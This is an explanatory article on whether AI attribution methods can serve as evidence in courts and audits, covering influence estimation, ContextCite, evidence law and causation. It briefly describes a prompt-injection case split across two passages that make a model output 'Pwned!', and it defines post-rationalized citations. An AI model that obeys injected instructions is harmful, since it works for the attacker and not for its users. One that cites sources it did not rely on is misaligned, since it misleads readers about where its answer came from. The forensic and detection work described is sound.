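# Can AI attribution methods serve as evidence of what shaped an output?

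## What attribution methods claim and what evidence has to show

Attribution is the claim that a particular input to an AI model contributed to a particular output. The input may be a document in the training data, a passage in the prompt, or a source that the model cites. Researchers built many attribution methods to debug models, for example by finding mislabelled training examples. There is now interest in using the same methods for copyright audits and misinformation investigations, where the results may have to persuade a judge or an auditor. Whether the results should persuade them depends on what the method measured, and that depends on how models produce outputs.

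### How a language model produces an output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the model. A large model has billions of weights.

Training sets the weights. The training program runs the model on a piece of text, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and computes a loss: a number that is low when the model gave the actual tokens a high probability. It then computes the gradient, a list showing for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of text. With θ for the weights, ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on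 a document z and η for the step size, one step on one document is

θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Every training document affects the same weights, and the finished model contains no record of which document changed which weight. Brando (2025), in *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament, compares the model to a rubber sheet on which each training example exerts a small pull. He calls the missing record a "traceability gap". In his view, attribution is possible in principle, but as of July 2025 the techniques were only at the proof-of-concept stage for large models.

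When someone uses the model, the weights stay fixed. The program gives the model the user's question and any other text the system supplies, picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, the log-probability, because it turns the product into a sum. For an answer y of m tokens, given the text x:

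log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. Attribution methods can measure how much this log-probability changes when the input changes. If deleting a page from the prompt cuts the probability from 0.36 to 0.0036, the log-probability drops by about 4.6. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability, so the same quantity can be used to study the influence of training documents.

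Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches passages from the web or a database and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so a fact in an answer can come from the weights, the prompt, or both.

### Claims about training data, context and citations

Suppose a newspaper tests the tap water in a city's 60 schools and reports too much lead at 14 of them. A year later, a parent asks a chatbot whether the water is safe. The chatbot searches the web, answers that 14 of 60 schools failed a lead test, and links to the site of a parents' association. The newspaper believes the finding came from its article.

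It might mean that the article was in the training data and contributed to the answer from there. This is training-data attribution, which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, define as measuring the influence of training items on a model's behaviour. The direct test is to train the model again without the article, keep everything else the same, and compare. If f is the behaviour of interest, say the log-probability of the words "14 of 60", the leave-one-out effect of the article z is

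f(θ) − f(θ₋z)

where θ₋z stands for the weights after training without it. Retraining a large model for every document in question costs too much, so most methods estimate this effect or replace it with something easier to compute.

The newspaper might instead mean that the chatbot's search fetched the article and the model took the number from the prompt. That is a claim of context attribution, and testing it takes far less compute because one only has to run the model again without the article. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats such a re-run as the reference standard, but only where one can remove the item without changing the task.

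The citation to the parents' association is correct if the association's page supports the statement that 14 of 60 schools failed. It is faithful if the model relied on that page when it produced the statement. A correct citation is unfaithful if the model got the figure from its weights or from another page in the prompt, then added a link that supports it, which is called post-rationalization.

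The field has long confused different meanings of "attribution." *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, where a source supports an output, from contributive attribution, where a source influenced it. The paper describes both with one procedure, which scores each pair of output passage and source and keeps the pairs that reach a cutoff. Only the scoring function determines whether the resulting list contains supporting sources or influential ones. The simplest function gives 1 if the passage appears word for word in the source and 0 if it does not, which shows whether the wording matches but not whether the source influenced the output. Anyone who receives a list of "attributions" as evidence therefore needs to know the scoring function before interpreting it.

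### Resemblance, membership, support and cause

"The chatbot got this from us" can stand for any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would show it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The answer resembles the article | A comparison of the two texts | Whether the wording or the figure came by another route, such as a rewrite on another site |
| The model trained on the article | The developer's records, or long passages of the article extracted from the model | Whether the article affected this answer |
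| The article supports the answer | A reader finds "14 of 60" in the article | Whether the model ever processed the article |
| The article caused the answer | A comparison with what the model produces without the article | Whether other sources contributed as well |

An experiment in *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) separates documents that support an answer from documents that only resemble the one that does. Li and her colleagues generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, trained nine open-weight models further on them, and asked the models questions, so they knew which article held each answer. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and much of its wording but delete or alter the fact that the question needs. The strongest of eleven text-search methods put a version of the true source among its top ten documents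 in 37.3% of cases, averaged over models and styles of question. A ranking model they trained to reject anti-documents reached 52.2%.

Even for that better method, Li and colleagues describe a high rank as "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". Their models trained on both the original articles and paraphrases of them, and the scoring accepts any of these versions as correct. A hit therefore does not show whether the model learned the fact from the original or from a paraphrase. Likewise, the newspaper could not tell from a high rank alone whether a model learned the story from its article or from a site that rewrote it.

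A membership inference test estimates, from how a model responds to an item, whether the developer trained on that item. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which deals with images, points out that a positive result supports a claim about the dataset but not about influence on what the model later produced. Even if the newspaper proved that its whole archive was in the training data, it would not have shown where "14 of 60" came from.

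Worledge and colleagues note that training-data methods also sometimes flag documents whose content has nothing to do with the output. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that in music models, a few training pieces tend to rank as the most influential for almost every piece the model generates. It proposes splitting each score into an influence on the model as a whole, an influence on a group of similar outputs, and an influence on the single output in dispute. In every model and method tested, the first two parts were too large to ignore. If language models behave the same way as music models, a high score for the newspaper's article might only mean that the article matters a little to everything the model writes.

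Even a claim that an article caused an output is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison. Suppose thirty sites copied the story and all thirty copies were in the training data. Removing only the newspaper's article might change nothing, while removing the copies as well might make the figure disappear from the answer. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) makes the general point that influence depends on the behaviour measured, the change made to the document, and the training process assumed to follow. Different choices can produce different rankings, so two experts could report opposite results about the same article and both be right.

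### Admissibility, weight and the burden of proof

Admissibility is whether a judge or jury may consider a piece of evidence at all. Weight is how much the evidence counts once it is admitted. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact stays in doubt, and how convinced the judge or jury must be. In the US, the claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the fact is more likely than not true, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

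The side with the burden of proof often lacks the data it needs. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a lawsuit over Workday's hiring software in which the plaintiffs asked for records of how the software had scored applicants. Workday said its customers controlled the records, but the customers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday because the records were on its servers. Similarly, a newspaper testing an attribution claim may need the model's training data and weights, which the developer holds.

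US federal courts decide whether to admit expert evidence under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. In the wording of the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness who is qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give an opinion if the party offering it shows the court that each of the following is more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or to decide a disputed fact;
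- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The phrase "more likely than not" and the present form of (d) date from an amendment that took effect in December 2023. Capra (2024), who drafts the committee's proposals as its reporter, explains the reasons in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. Many courts had treated a thin factual basis or a misapplied method as a question of how much weight the testimony deserved, and had left it to the jury. The committee wanted judges to rule on these defects themselves and to exclude opinions that go further than the method allows. In a digest of cases, Capra found such overstatement in the forensic testimony of about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases.

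Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to be reliable, which is a lower bar than being correct. A judge may admit an opinion that turns out to be wrong, or admit two experts who used competing methods and disagree. According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code, once a judge has found that an expert has a sufficient basis, the fact that the expert has not read every study goes to the weight of the testimony rather than its admissibility. By the same logic, testing an attribution method on 300 outputs when 1,000 would have been better affects the weight of the expert's testimony, but an expert who never tested the method on a comparable model might be excluded.

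For judging reliability, the Supreme Court gave trial judges a checklist in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Daubert factors are:

1. whether anyone can test the technique or theory, or has tested it;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards and controls exist for its use;
5. whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

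No single factor is decisive, and judges may consider others, including two in the committee's notes that bear directly on attribution. The first is whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations, which for the newspaper are the copies of its story and the pages that the chatbot's search fetched. The second is whether the expert has drawn an unfounded conclusion from an accepted premise. An expert who measured resemblance but testified about cause would be making this mistake. According to the notes, exclusion is the exception, and lawyers normally challenge shaky but admissible evidence through cross-examination.

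Some US states still apply the older Frye test, which requires a scientific method to have gained general acceptance in its field (Singh and Devi, 2026, *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*). A separate federal rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, was still a proposal when the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put it on its May 2026 agenda.

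Civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, generally have no jury in civil cases to protect from unreliable evidence, and they rely less on rules about what evidence can be admitted. Under the principle of free evaluation of evidence, the judge weighs everything the parties have presented. Section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, for example, requires the court to decide by its own conviction whether an assertion is true and to give its reasons in the judgment. A weak attribution method is therefore more likely to be admitted in these countries than in a US federal court, and the court addresses its reliability in the reasons for the judgment rather than when deciding whether to admit it.

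Auditors have no gatekeeper to screen their evidence, but international auditing standards require it to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is about quantity, and auditors need more evidence when the risk of a material error is higher. Appropriateness is about quality, which means the evidence must be reliable and relevant to the conclusion. More evidence does not make up for poor quality. Ten thousand similarity scores are still only evidence of similarity, so an auditor who has to report on causes needs some test of cause.

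### Why debugging asks for less than a verdict

A developer who wants to know why a model gives a wrong answer can tolerate many false leads. She reads the ten documents a method ranks highest, discards the irrelevant ones, corrects or removes a suspicious one, and checks whether the model improves. A method that finds the source half the time saves her a lot of reading, and she catches its mistakes with her follow-up experiment.

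A court has to judge one output and one document, and an error harms the losing side. In *DataDignity*, the list of ten contained a version of the true source for only 52.2% of the questions. That figure is an average, so it doesn't give the probability that the top document is the right one in a particular case. A ranking also has a top document even when the true source is missing from the collection. The experiment always included the true source, but in the newspaper's case its presence may be in dispute.

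Li and colleagues therefore offer their method as an aid for human reviewers and advise against using it to assign legal or causal responsibility. An expert using such a method in court would need error rates for the specific claim being made, measured on a comparable model and including cases where the suspected document did not influence the output. Similarly, the committee's note to the 2023 amendment says that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of how often a forensic expert's method is wrong.

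## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

To test whether the newspaper's article caused the chatbot's answer, an expert first has to settle the three choices on which influence depends, according to *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*:

- The behaviour is the number that should change, such as the log-probability of the words "14 of 60".
- The intervention is the change to the training data. The expert might delete the article, alter the figure in it, or give it more weight in training.
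- The counterfactual training process produces the model for comparison. She might retrain from scratch on the altered data, or take the finished model and train it a little further.

With B for the behaviour, q for the question, θ for the actual weights and θ′ for the weights after the intervention and the training process, the influence is

E[B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ)]

where E means the average over whatever is random in training. For deletion and full retraining, this is the leave-one-out effect with the sign reversed.

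### How much each choice matters

The same paper reports an experiment that varied one part at a time. The researchers used a simple classifier and FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence. The classifier's loss has a single lowest point, which let them compute the effects accurately. Differences between rankings therefore came from the part that was varied and not from poor estimates.

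They compared rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. A tau of 0.408 means the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order.

| Part varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, and the correct class's lead over the runner-up | 0.747 |
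| Behaviour | Loss, and the correct class's raw score (its logit) | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Deleting a picture, and giving it very slightly more weight | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Deleting a picture, and giving it much more weight | 0.771 |
| Process | One further training step, and five steps | 0.957 |
| Process | One further training step, and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

Influence functions rely on the inverse-Hessian response, which describes how the best parameters would shift if one picture's weight in training changed slightly and training ran to its lowest point again. Its ranking of pictures was almost unrelated to the one-step ranking, and the two measures agreed on whether a picture raised or lowered the loss only 51.7% of the time, which is about chance. The top 5% of the two lists overlapped by 38%, well above chance. In a check with a small neural network, even deleting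 a picture (in a version computed near the trained model) and giving it extra weight produced unrelated rankings.

The choice of behaviour also matters for language models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 5,000 science questions with worked explanations, after putting a wrong answer into 500 examples and a mismatched explanation into another 500. Attribution methods that measured the score of the answer token found the wrong answers well, with an average precision between 0.64 and 0.94, where random guessing gives about 0.10. When the same methods measured the loss on the explanation, they scored between 0.11 and 0.13. The order reversed for mismatched explanations. A method based on gradient similarity scored 0.596 when it measured the explanation loss and 0.242 when it measured the answer's lead over the other choices. The newspaper's expert should therefore measure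 the words "14 of 60" and not the whole answer, because the model could have learned much of that answer from any article about school water.

Every attribution method implies a specification, even if its user does not state one. An expert who tells the court they will measure the effect of deleting data and retraining, but then uses an influence function, has to show that the two methods agree for the model in dispute. When two experts disagree, they should first check whether their specifications match. If they do, at least one of the estimates is inaccurate.

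### When several documents state the same fact

Suppose three documents in the training data state that 14 of 60 schools failed: the newspaper's article and two copies. Retraining with fewer of them gives these invented but plausible results:

| Documents left | Probability of "14 of 60" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 0 | 2% |

Deleting any one document causes a drop of one percentage point, but deleting all three causes a drop of 93. An expert who tests them separately and adds up the effects gets three points, and might conclude that the model learned the figure elsewhere. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that leave-one-out removes only the information unique to a document, because information it shares with other documents stays in the training data.

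The effect of deleting a group S is the leave-group-out effect, f(θ) − f(θ₋S). Standard influence functions estimate it by summing the effects of single documents, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. The approximation makes these effects additive, but the true effect need not equal their sum. The sum can be too small or too large. For example, adding any one of the three documents to the training data of a model that had none of them gains 83 points, so summing would predict an impossible gain of 249 for all three. Heo and colleagues add a correction for each pair of documents, and the corrected estimates matched actual retraining more closely in all six of their tests on small models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found, using invented facts, that redundancy also makes attribution methods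 less accurate.

The article's measured effect depends on which other documents are present. It is one point if both copies stay and 83 points if both are removed. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages a document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents. Here each document gets 31 points. But the Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit, and it may be of no use to a court if the legal test is whether the article was necessary.

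Testing a group of documents also requires a rule for which documents belong to it. If the group includes a city report that published the figure independently, deleting the group no longer isolates what came from the newspaper. If the group is large enough, the test becomes trivial, since deleting every document in English would also remove the answer. The expert can guard against this by deleting the same number of unrelated documents as a control. She also needs evidence from outside the model that the copies derive from the article, such as publication dates and the same errors appearing in both.

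### Necessary causes and contributing causes in law

Under the usual legal test, called "but for" causation, an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the training data contains three copies of a figure, each copy fails this test because the model would still have learned the figure from the other two, even though it did learn the figure from the training data. Lawyers call this the problem of overdetermined causes.

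The UK Supreme Court's *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) concerned businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some of their policies covered losses that followed cases of the disease within 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the cases near any one business. The court accepted that this was probably true, but refused to make the but-for test a minimum requirement for causation. It agreed with the trial court that all the cases in the country were "equal causes" of the restrictions.

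The judges gave examples in which the but-for test excludes obvious causes. In one, two separate fires combine to burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. In another, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it seems right to call each push a cause. The judges added that the but-for test gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases.

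The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Burrage had sold heroin to a man who took it with several other drugs and died. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug. Neither medical expert could say whether the man would have lived without the heroin, although one said that his death would have been much less likely. The jury had convicted after the judge told it that a contributing cause was enough. The Supreme Court reversed because it read "results from" as requiring but-for causation. The Court noted that Congress could have written "substantial" or "contributing" factor into the statute but had not. It left open what happens when several causes are each sufficient alone.

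The two decisions interpret an insurance policy and a criminal statute, so neither settles the test for a claim about AI training data. But they show that the expert needs to know the legal test before designing the experiment. To test for but-for causation, she keeps the copies in the training data and compares training with and without the article. In the example, removing the article lowers the probability from 95% to 94%. To show that the article was sufficient, she removes both copies and repeats the comparison. The probability is then 85% with the article and 2% without it. If the model learns the figure only after training on many copies, the article resembles one of the people pushing the bus. In that case, she has to vary the number of copies and show how the probability rises as copies are added.

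### Why the comparison has to cover many training runs

Training usually starts from random weights and processes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the expert retrains once without the article and the probability of "14 of 60" falls by three percentage points, this random variation alone may have caused the drop.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the result of training as a probability distribution. It defines a document's influence as the difference between the distribution of models trained with the document and the distribution of models trained without it. The most common measure is the change in the mean. Others are the change in variance (how widely the results spread) and the Wasserstein distance (how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other).

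These measures can pick out different documents. In a small regression task, removing the training point with the largest Wasserstein distance changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much less certain. A different point moved the average most. Similarly, an article could leave a figure's average probability almost unchanged but make that probability more consistent from one run to the next.

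Critics have noted that influence functions poorly predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that the effect of one document is tiny compared with random variation, so researchers need many runs to observe it. Suppose the probability in the example has a standard deviation of three points between runs. The expert then needs about 72 runs with the article and 72 without it for the article's one-point effect to reach twice its standard error. A handful of runs is enough to detect the 93-point effect of all three documents.

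Pairing each deletion run with a full run that has the same starting weights and document order reduces the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) did this and still used 2,550 training runs to measure 50 single deletions from a set of only 1,024 text sequences.

A court also usually wants to know about the disputed answer from the one model the company deployed, not an average over many runs. Retraining shows what the training procedure tends to produce with and without the article. Applying that result to a single model requires an inference, much like going from "much less likely" to "would have lived" in *Burrage*. The inference is safe when the two distributions of answers barely overlap, and it weakens as the overlap grows.

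### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses that overlap to define influence. An observer receives a measurement from a trained model and has to decide between two hypotheses: the training data included the documents in question, or it didn't. The easier it is to tell, the greater the documents' influence.

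The observer makes a type I error by concluding that the documents were missing when they were present, and a type II error by concluding that they were present when they were missing. A stricter rule for declaring documents missing produces fewer type I errors but more type II errors. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible type II error rate for each type I error rate.

Panda and colleagues argue that for models trained in many small, similar steps, the curve approaches the one for two normal distributions whose means lie μ standard deviations apart. A single number then describes the influence. With α for the type I rate, β for the type II rate, and Φ⁻¹ for the function that converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve,

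μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

In the water example, deleting the article alone shifts the mean by one point against a standard deviation of three, so μ is about 0.33 if the results are roughly normal. An observer who accepts type I errors 5% of the time would then miss about 90% of the deletions. If the spread stays similar, deleting all three documents gives a μ of about 31, and the observer would almost never be wrong.

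Reporting μ prevents a common misuse of statistical significance. With enough training runs, even a trivial difference in means becomes significant. More runs make the estimate of μ more precise, but they do not make μ larger. The two error rates describe how well someone could tell, from one trained model, whether a document was missing from its training data. Neither is the probability that an accusation against a developer is false, so both need careful explanation in court.

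A single number can also omit a difference that matters. Panda and colleagues compare two harmful training examples. Deleting one always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting the other raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. Someone who trains once would rather delete the first, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from deleting the second.

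Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs with the documents and hundreds without, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from gradients in one run. They also tested influence functions, an existing method. Swapping the order of two training images lowered the score of one of them from 8.65 to 3.42. They then measured how closely the examples each method picked out matched across repeated runs, on a scale where 1 means identical selections. Influence functions scored 0.567, and the method Panda and colleagues propose scored 0.938. This scale measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a method that made the same mistake every time would score 1.

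### The linear datamodeling score

A claimant who can't afford to retrain the model for every document needs a way to check a method's predictions against a limited number of retrained models. The most common check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced in *TRAK* (2023). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and train models on each subset. For each subset they add up the scores that the method gave to the documents in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the measured behaviour, averaged over many outputs. *FrED* (2026) writes it for a single output z as

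LDS = ρ( {f(z; θ(Sⱼ))}, {g(z, Sⱼ)} )

where θ(Sⱼ) stands for the weights after training on subset Sⱼ, g is the sum of the scores in that subset, and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks.

We can work through a small example by hand with four documents. A is the newspaper's article, B is a copy of it, C is a background piece on lead pipes and D is a recipe. A method scores them 5, 4, 2 and 0, in that order. There are six ways to choose two of the four documents. The last column shows the squared difference between the ranks.

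| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Measured rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 1 | 88% | 3 | 4 |
| A, C | 7 | 2 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 6 | 3 | 89% | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 5 | 4 | 84% | 5 | 1 |
| B, D | 4 | 5 | 85% | 4 | 1 |
| C, D | 2 | 6 | 4% | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. The method's worst mistake is to put A and B first. Each has a high score, but together they add little because one copies the other.

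An LDS of 0.77 is not an error rate, so it does not mean that the method is right 77% of the time. The LDS also ignores the size of effects. If the last subset had given 80% instead of 4%, the LDS would be the same, although the article and its copy would then hardly matter. A method that can predict the effect of removing half the data may still be unable to judge the effect of one document. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that researchers prefer groups of training examples because their effects are more stable. That stability also makes the test easier than the newspaper's question.

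The LDS can also understate how well someone could predict a group's effect. In one experiment in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a model's direct predictions for each subset had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the measured results, while the sums of its single scores had a correlation of 0.386.

Random variation in training lowers the score further. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive the size of this effect for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

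observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. For an image classifier, the estimated λ was 3.43, so a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.29 with one run per subset and 0.46 with five. For GPT-2, a small language model, the estimated λ was 0.39, and the same true correlation would appear as 0.58 with five runs. A low score may therefore reflect noisy training more than a bad method, so an expert who reports an LDS should also report R and an estimate of λ.

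### What to write down before running anything

An expert who can choose among four behaviours, three interventions and three training processes has 36 versions of the claim to try, and could report only the one that helps her client. Fixing the choices in a dated document before the first run prevents this. The newspaper's expert would record:

1. the exact question put to the model, the words whose probability she will measure, and how she will treat other wordings such as "fourteen schools";
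2. the documents in dispute, with a rule for deciding what counts as a copy;
3. the intervention, including whether other text will replace what she deletes;
4. the training process, and, if she uses a smaller model than the chatbot's, the evidence that the two behave alike;
5. the legal test of causation and the comparison that matches it;
6. the number of runs, how she will pair them, and whether she will report the mean or the whole distribution;
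7. the attribution method, if she does not retrain for the claim itself, and the accuracy it must reach on the same behaviour and intervention;
8. the smallest effect that would support the claim, and the result that would refute it.

The finished claim about a group of copies might be: "Across 20 pairs of training runs, deleting the article and the listed copies lowers the average probability of '14 of 60' by at least 20 percentage points more than deleting the same number of unrelated news articles does." If the measured difference is five percentage points, the claim has failed.

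## Finding which part of the prompt shaped an answer

For a page that the chatbot's search fetched, the expert can run the comparison directly, without retraining the model or having to account for random variation between training runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this task context attribution in *ContextCite*. They call each part of the prompt being tested a source, which can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or even a word.

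### Removing one source at a time

The simplest test keeps the chatbot's answer as it was and measures how its probability changes. Let s be the disputed statement, here "14 of 60", let q be the question, and let r be the part of the answer that came before the statement. With C for the whole context and C₋ᵢ for the context without source i, the effect of the source is

log p(s | C, q, r) − log p(s | C₋ᵢ, q, r)

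This is the leave-one-out effect for a prompt. The model only computes probabilities for words that the expert supplies, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. Testing ten fetched pages takes eleven runs, one with the full prompt and one with each page removed.

As with training data, duplicates can hide a passage's effect. If the prompt also includes the parents' association's page, which repeats the figure, deleting only the article may barely change the answer.

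### How ContextCite scores sources

ContextCite removes many sources at once, in random combinations:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability ½ and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original statement.
4. Convert p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but log-odds have no limits, which suits a linear model.
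5. Repeat with new random combinations, 32 times or more.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sources present. Its weights are the attribution scores.

With vᵢ equal to 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is not, the fitted model is

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The fit uses LASSO, a type of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero. This works because most statements depend on only a few sources. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

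Suppose the prompt contains two sources, the newspaper's article (A) and the parents' page (B), and the expert runs all four combinations:

| Sources in the prompt | Log-odds of "14 of 60" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 88% |
| A only | 1.5 | 82% |
| B only | −0.5 | 38% |
| Neither | −1.0 | 27% |

Adding the article raises the log-odds by 2.5 whether or not the parents' page is there. Adding the parents' page raises them by 0.5 with or without the article. The weights are therefore 2.5 and 0.5, and with b = −1.0 the linear model reproduces all four results exactly. LASSO would shrink the weights slightly. The article multiplies the odds by about 12, and the page multiplies them by about 1.6.

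Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open-weight models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 runs per answer, it matched or beat removing one part of the prompt at a time, attention, gradients and text similarity. They also tested it on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a page the model will read. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

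They suggest holding back a few of the random removals and checking whether the fitted weights predict their effects. An expert witness should do this every time, because it measures the attribution's accuracy on the disputed answer rather than on a benchmark.

### When the model already knows the answer

Now suppose the four runs give log-odds of 2.0 with both sources, 1.9 with either one alone, and 1.8 with neither. Each source then has a weight of 0.1, and the model produces the figure with a probability of 86% even when the prompt contains neither source.

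Those weights correctly show that the answer did not need either page, but the newspaper may still have contributed, since the model may have learned the figure from the same article during training. A low score can therefore mean either that a source is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, created this overlap on purpose. They trained three open-weight models further on one collection of cybersecurity texts and kept a second collection out of the training. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context from three passages from each collection. They ran four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on the models before and after the extra training.

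The rankings of passages changed considerably, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale that gives the top places the most weight and where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess whether each passage's content was already in the model's weights. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. On the two smaller models, they tried every possible cut-off for the scores, and none did noticeably better.

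The usual accuracy measure, the linear datamodeling score, does not detect this problem. In the same paper, ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97 on three standard collections. Its weights predicted the effects of removals well, but they could not show whether knowledge came from the prompt or from the model.

Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a fault, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. One could reply that the scores are right, because the retrained model does depend less on the passage. The disagreement is about what the scores should measure. Removing a passage tests whether this model depended on it, but the newspaper may also want to know whether its reporting was the origin of the figure.

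The expert should therefore always report the run with no sources. If the model is already likely to give the figure in that run, she can change "14 of 60" in the article to "31 of 60" and see whether the answer changes to match. If it does, that is good evidence that the model can take the figure from the page, at least when the page contradicts what it learned in training. It is weaker evidence that the model did so for the original answer, when the two agreed.

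### Sources that duplicate or complete each other

A linear model assumes that each source adds the same amount regardless of what else is in the prompt. Two opposite patterns break this assumption and still produce the same weights:

| Sources in the prompt | Log-odds if either source is enough | Log-odds if the answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A only | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B only | 2.0 | −1.0 |
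| Neither | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Fitted weights (A, B) | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Neither source passes the but-for test if either one alone is enough to produce the answer, but each passes if the answer needs both. A court that saw only the weights could not tell these cases apart, so the expert should also give it the results of the individual runs. Testing the linear model on the held-back removals would also reveal the problem, because its predictions are off by 0.75 for every one of these log-odds.

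Duplicates also weaken the scores. If five pages contain the figure and any one of them is enough, a random removal deletes all five only once in 32 attempts on average, and each page's expected weight falls from 1.5 to about 0.19. More than a third of the time, none of 32 random removals would delete all five, and the fit would show no effect.

*TracLLM* (2025) presents a forensic method for these situations. After an attack, it searches a long context for the text that caused the harmful answer. It splits the context into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the best-scoring groups, halves them and repeats until only single passages remain. To score a group, it can use the Shapley value, which tries the group in combination with others. This lets it find an attack split between two distant passages, where one states that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!" and the other tells the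 model to output Bob's favourite phrase.

The paper proves that the search finds every responsible passage if two conditions hold. First, either any responsible passage is enough on its own to produce the answer, or the answer needs all of them. Second, the search keeps at least as many groups as there are responsible passages. Real prompts can mix the two patterns in the first condition, and the proof does not apply to those cases.

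### Faster methods for long prompts

Removing parts of the prompt to see how the answer changes is slow when the context is long, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer runs of the model. Gradient methods measure how quickly the answer's probability changes when the numbers that represent a prompt token change slightly. Attention methods use weights that the model computes anyway, which determine how much information it takes from each earlier token as it processes the current one.

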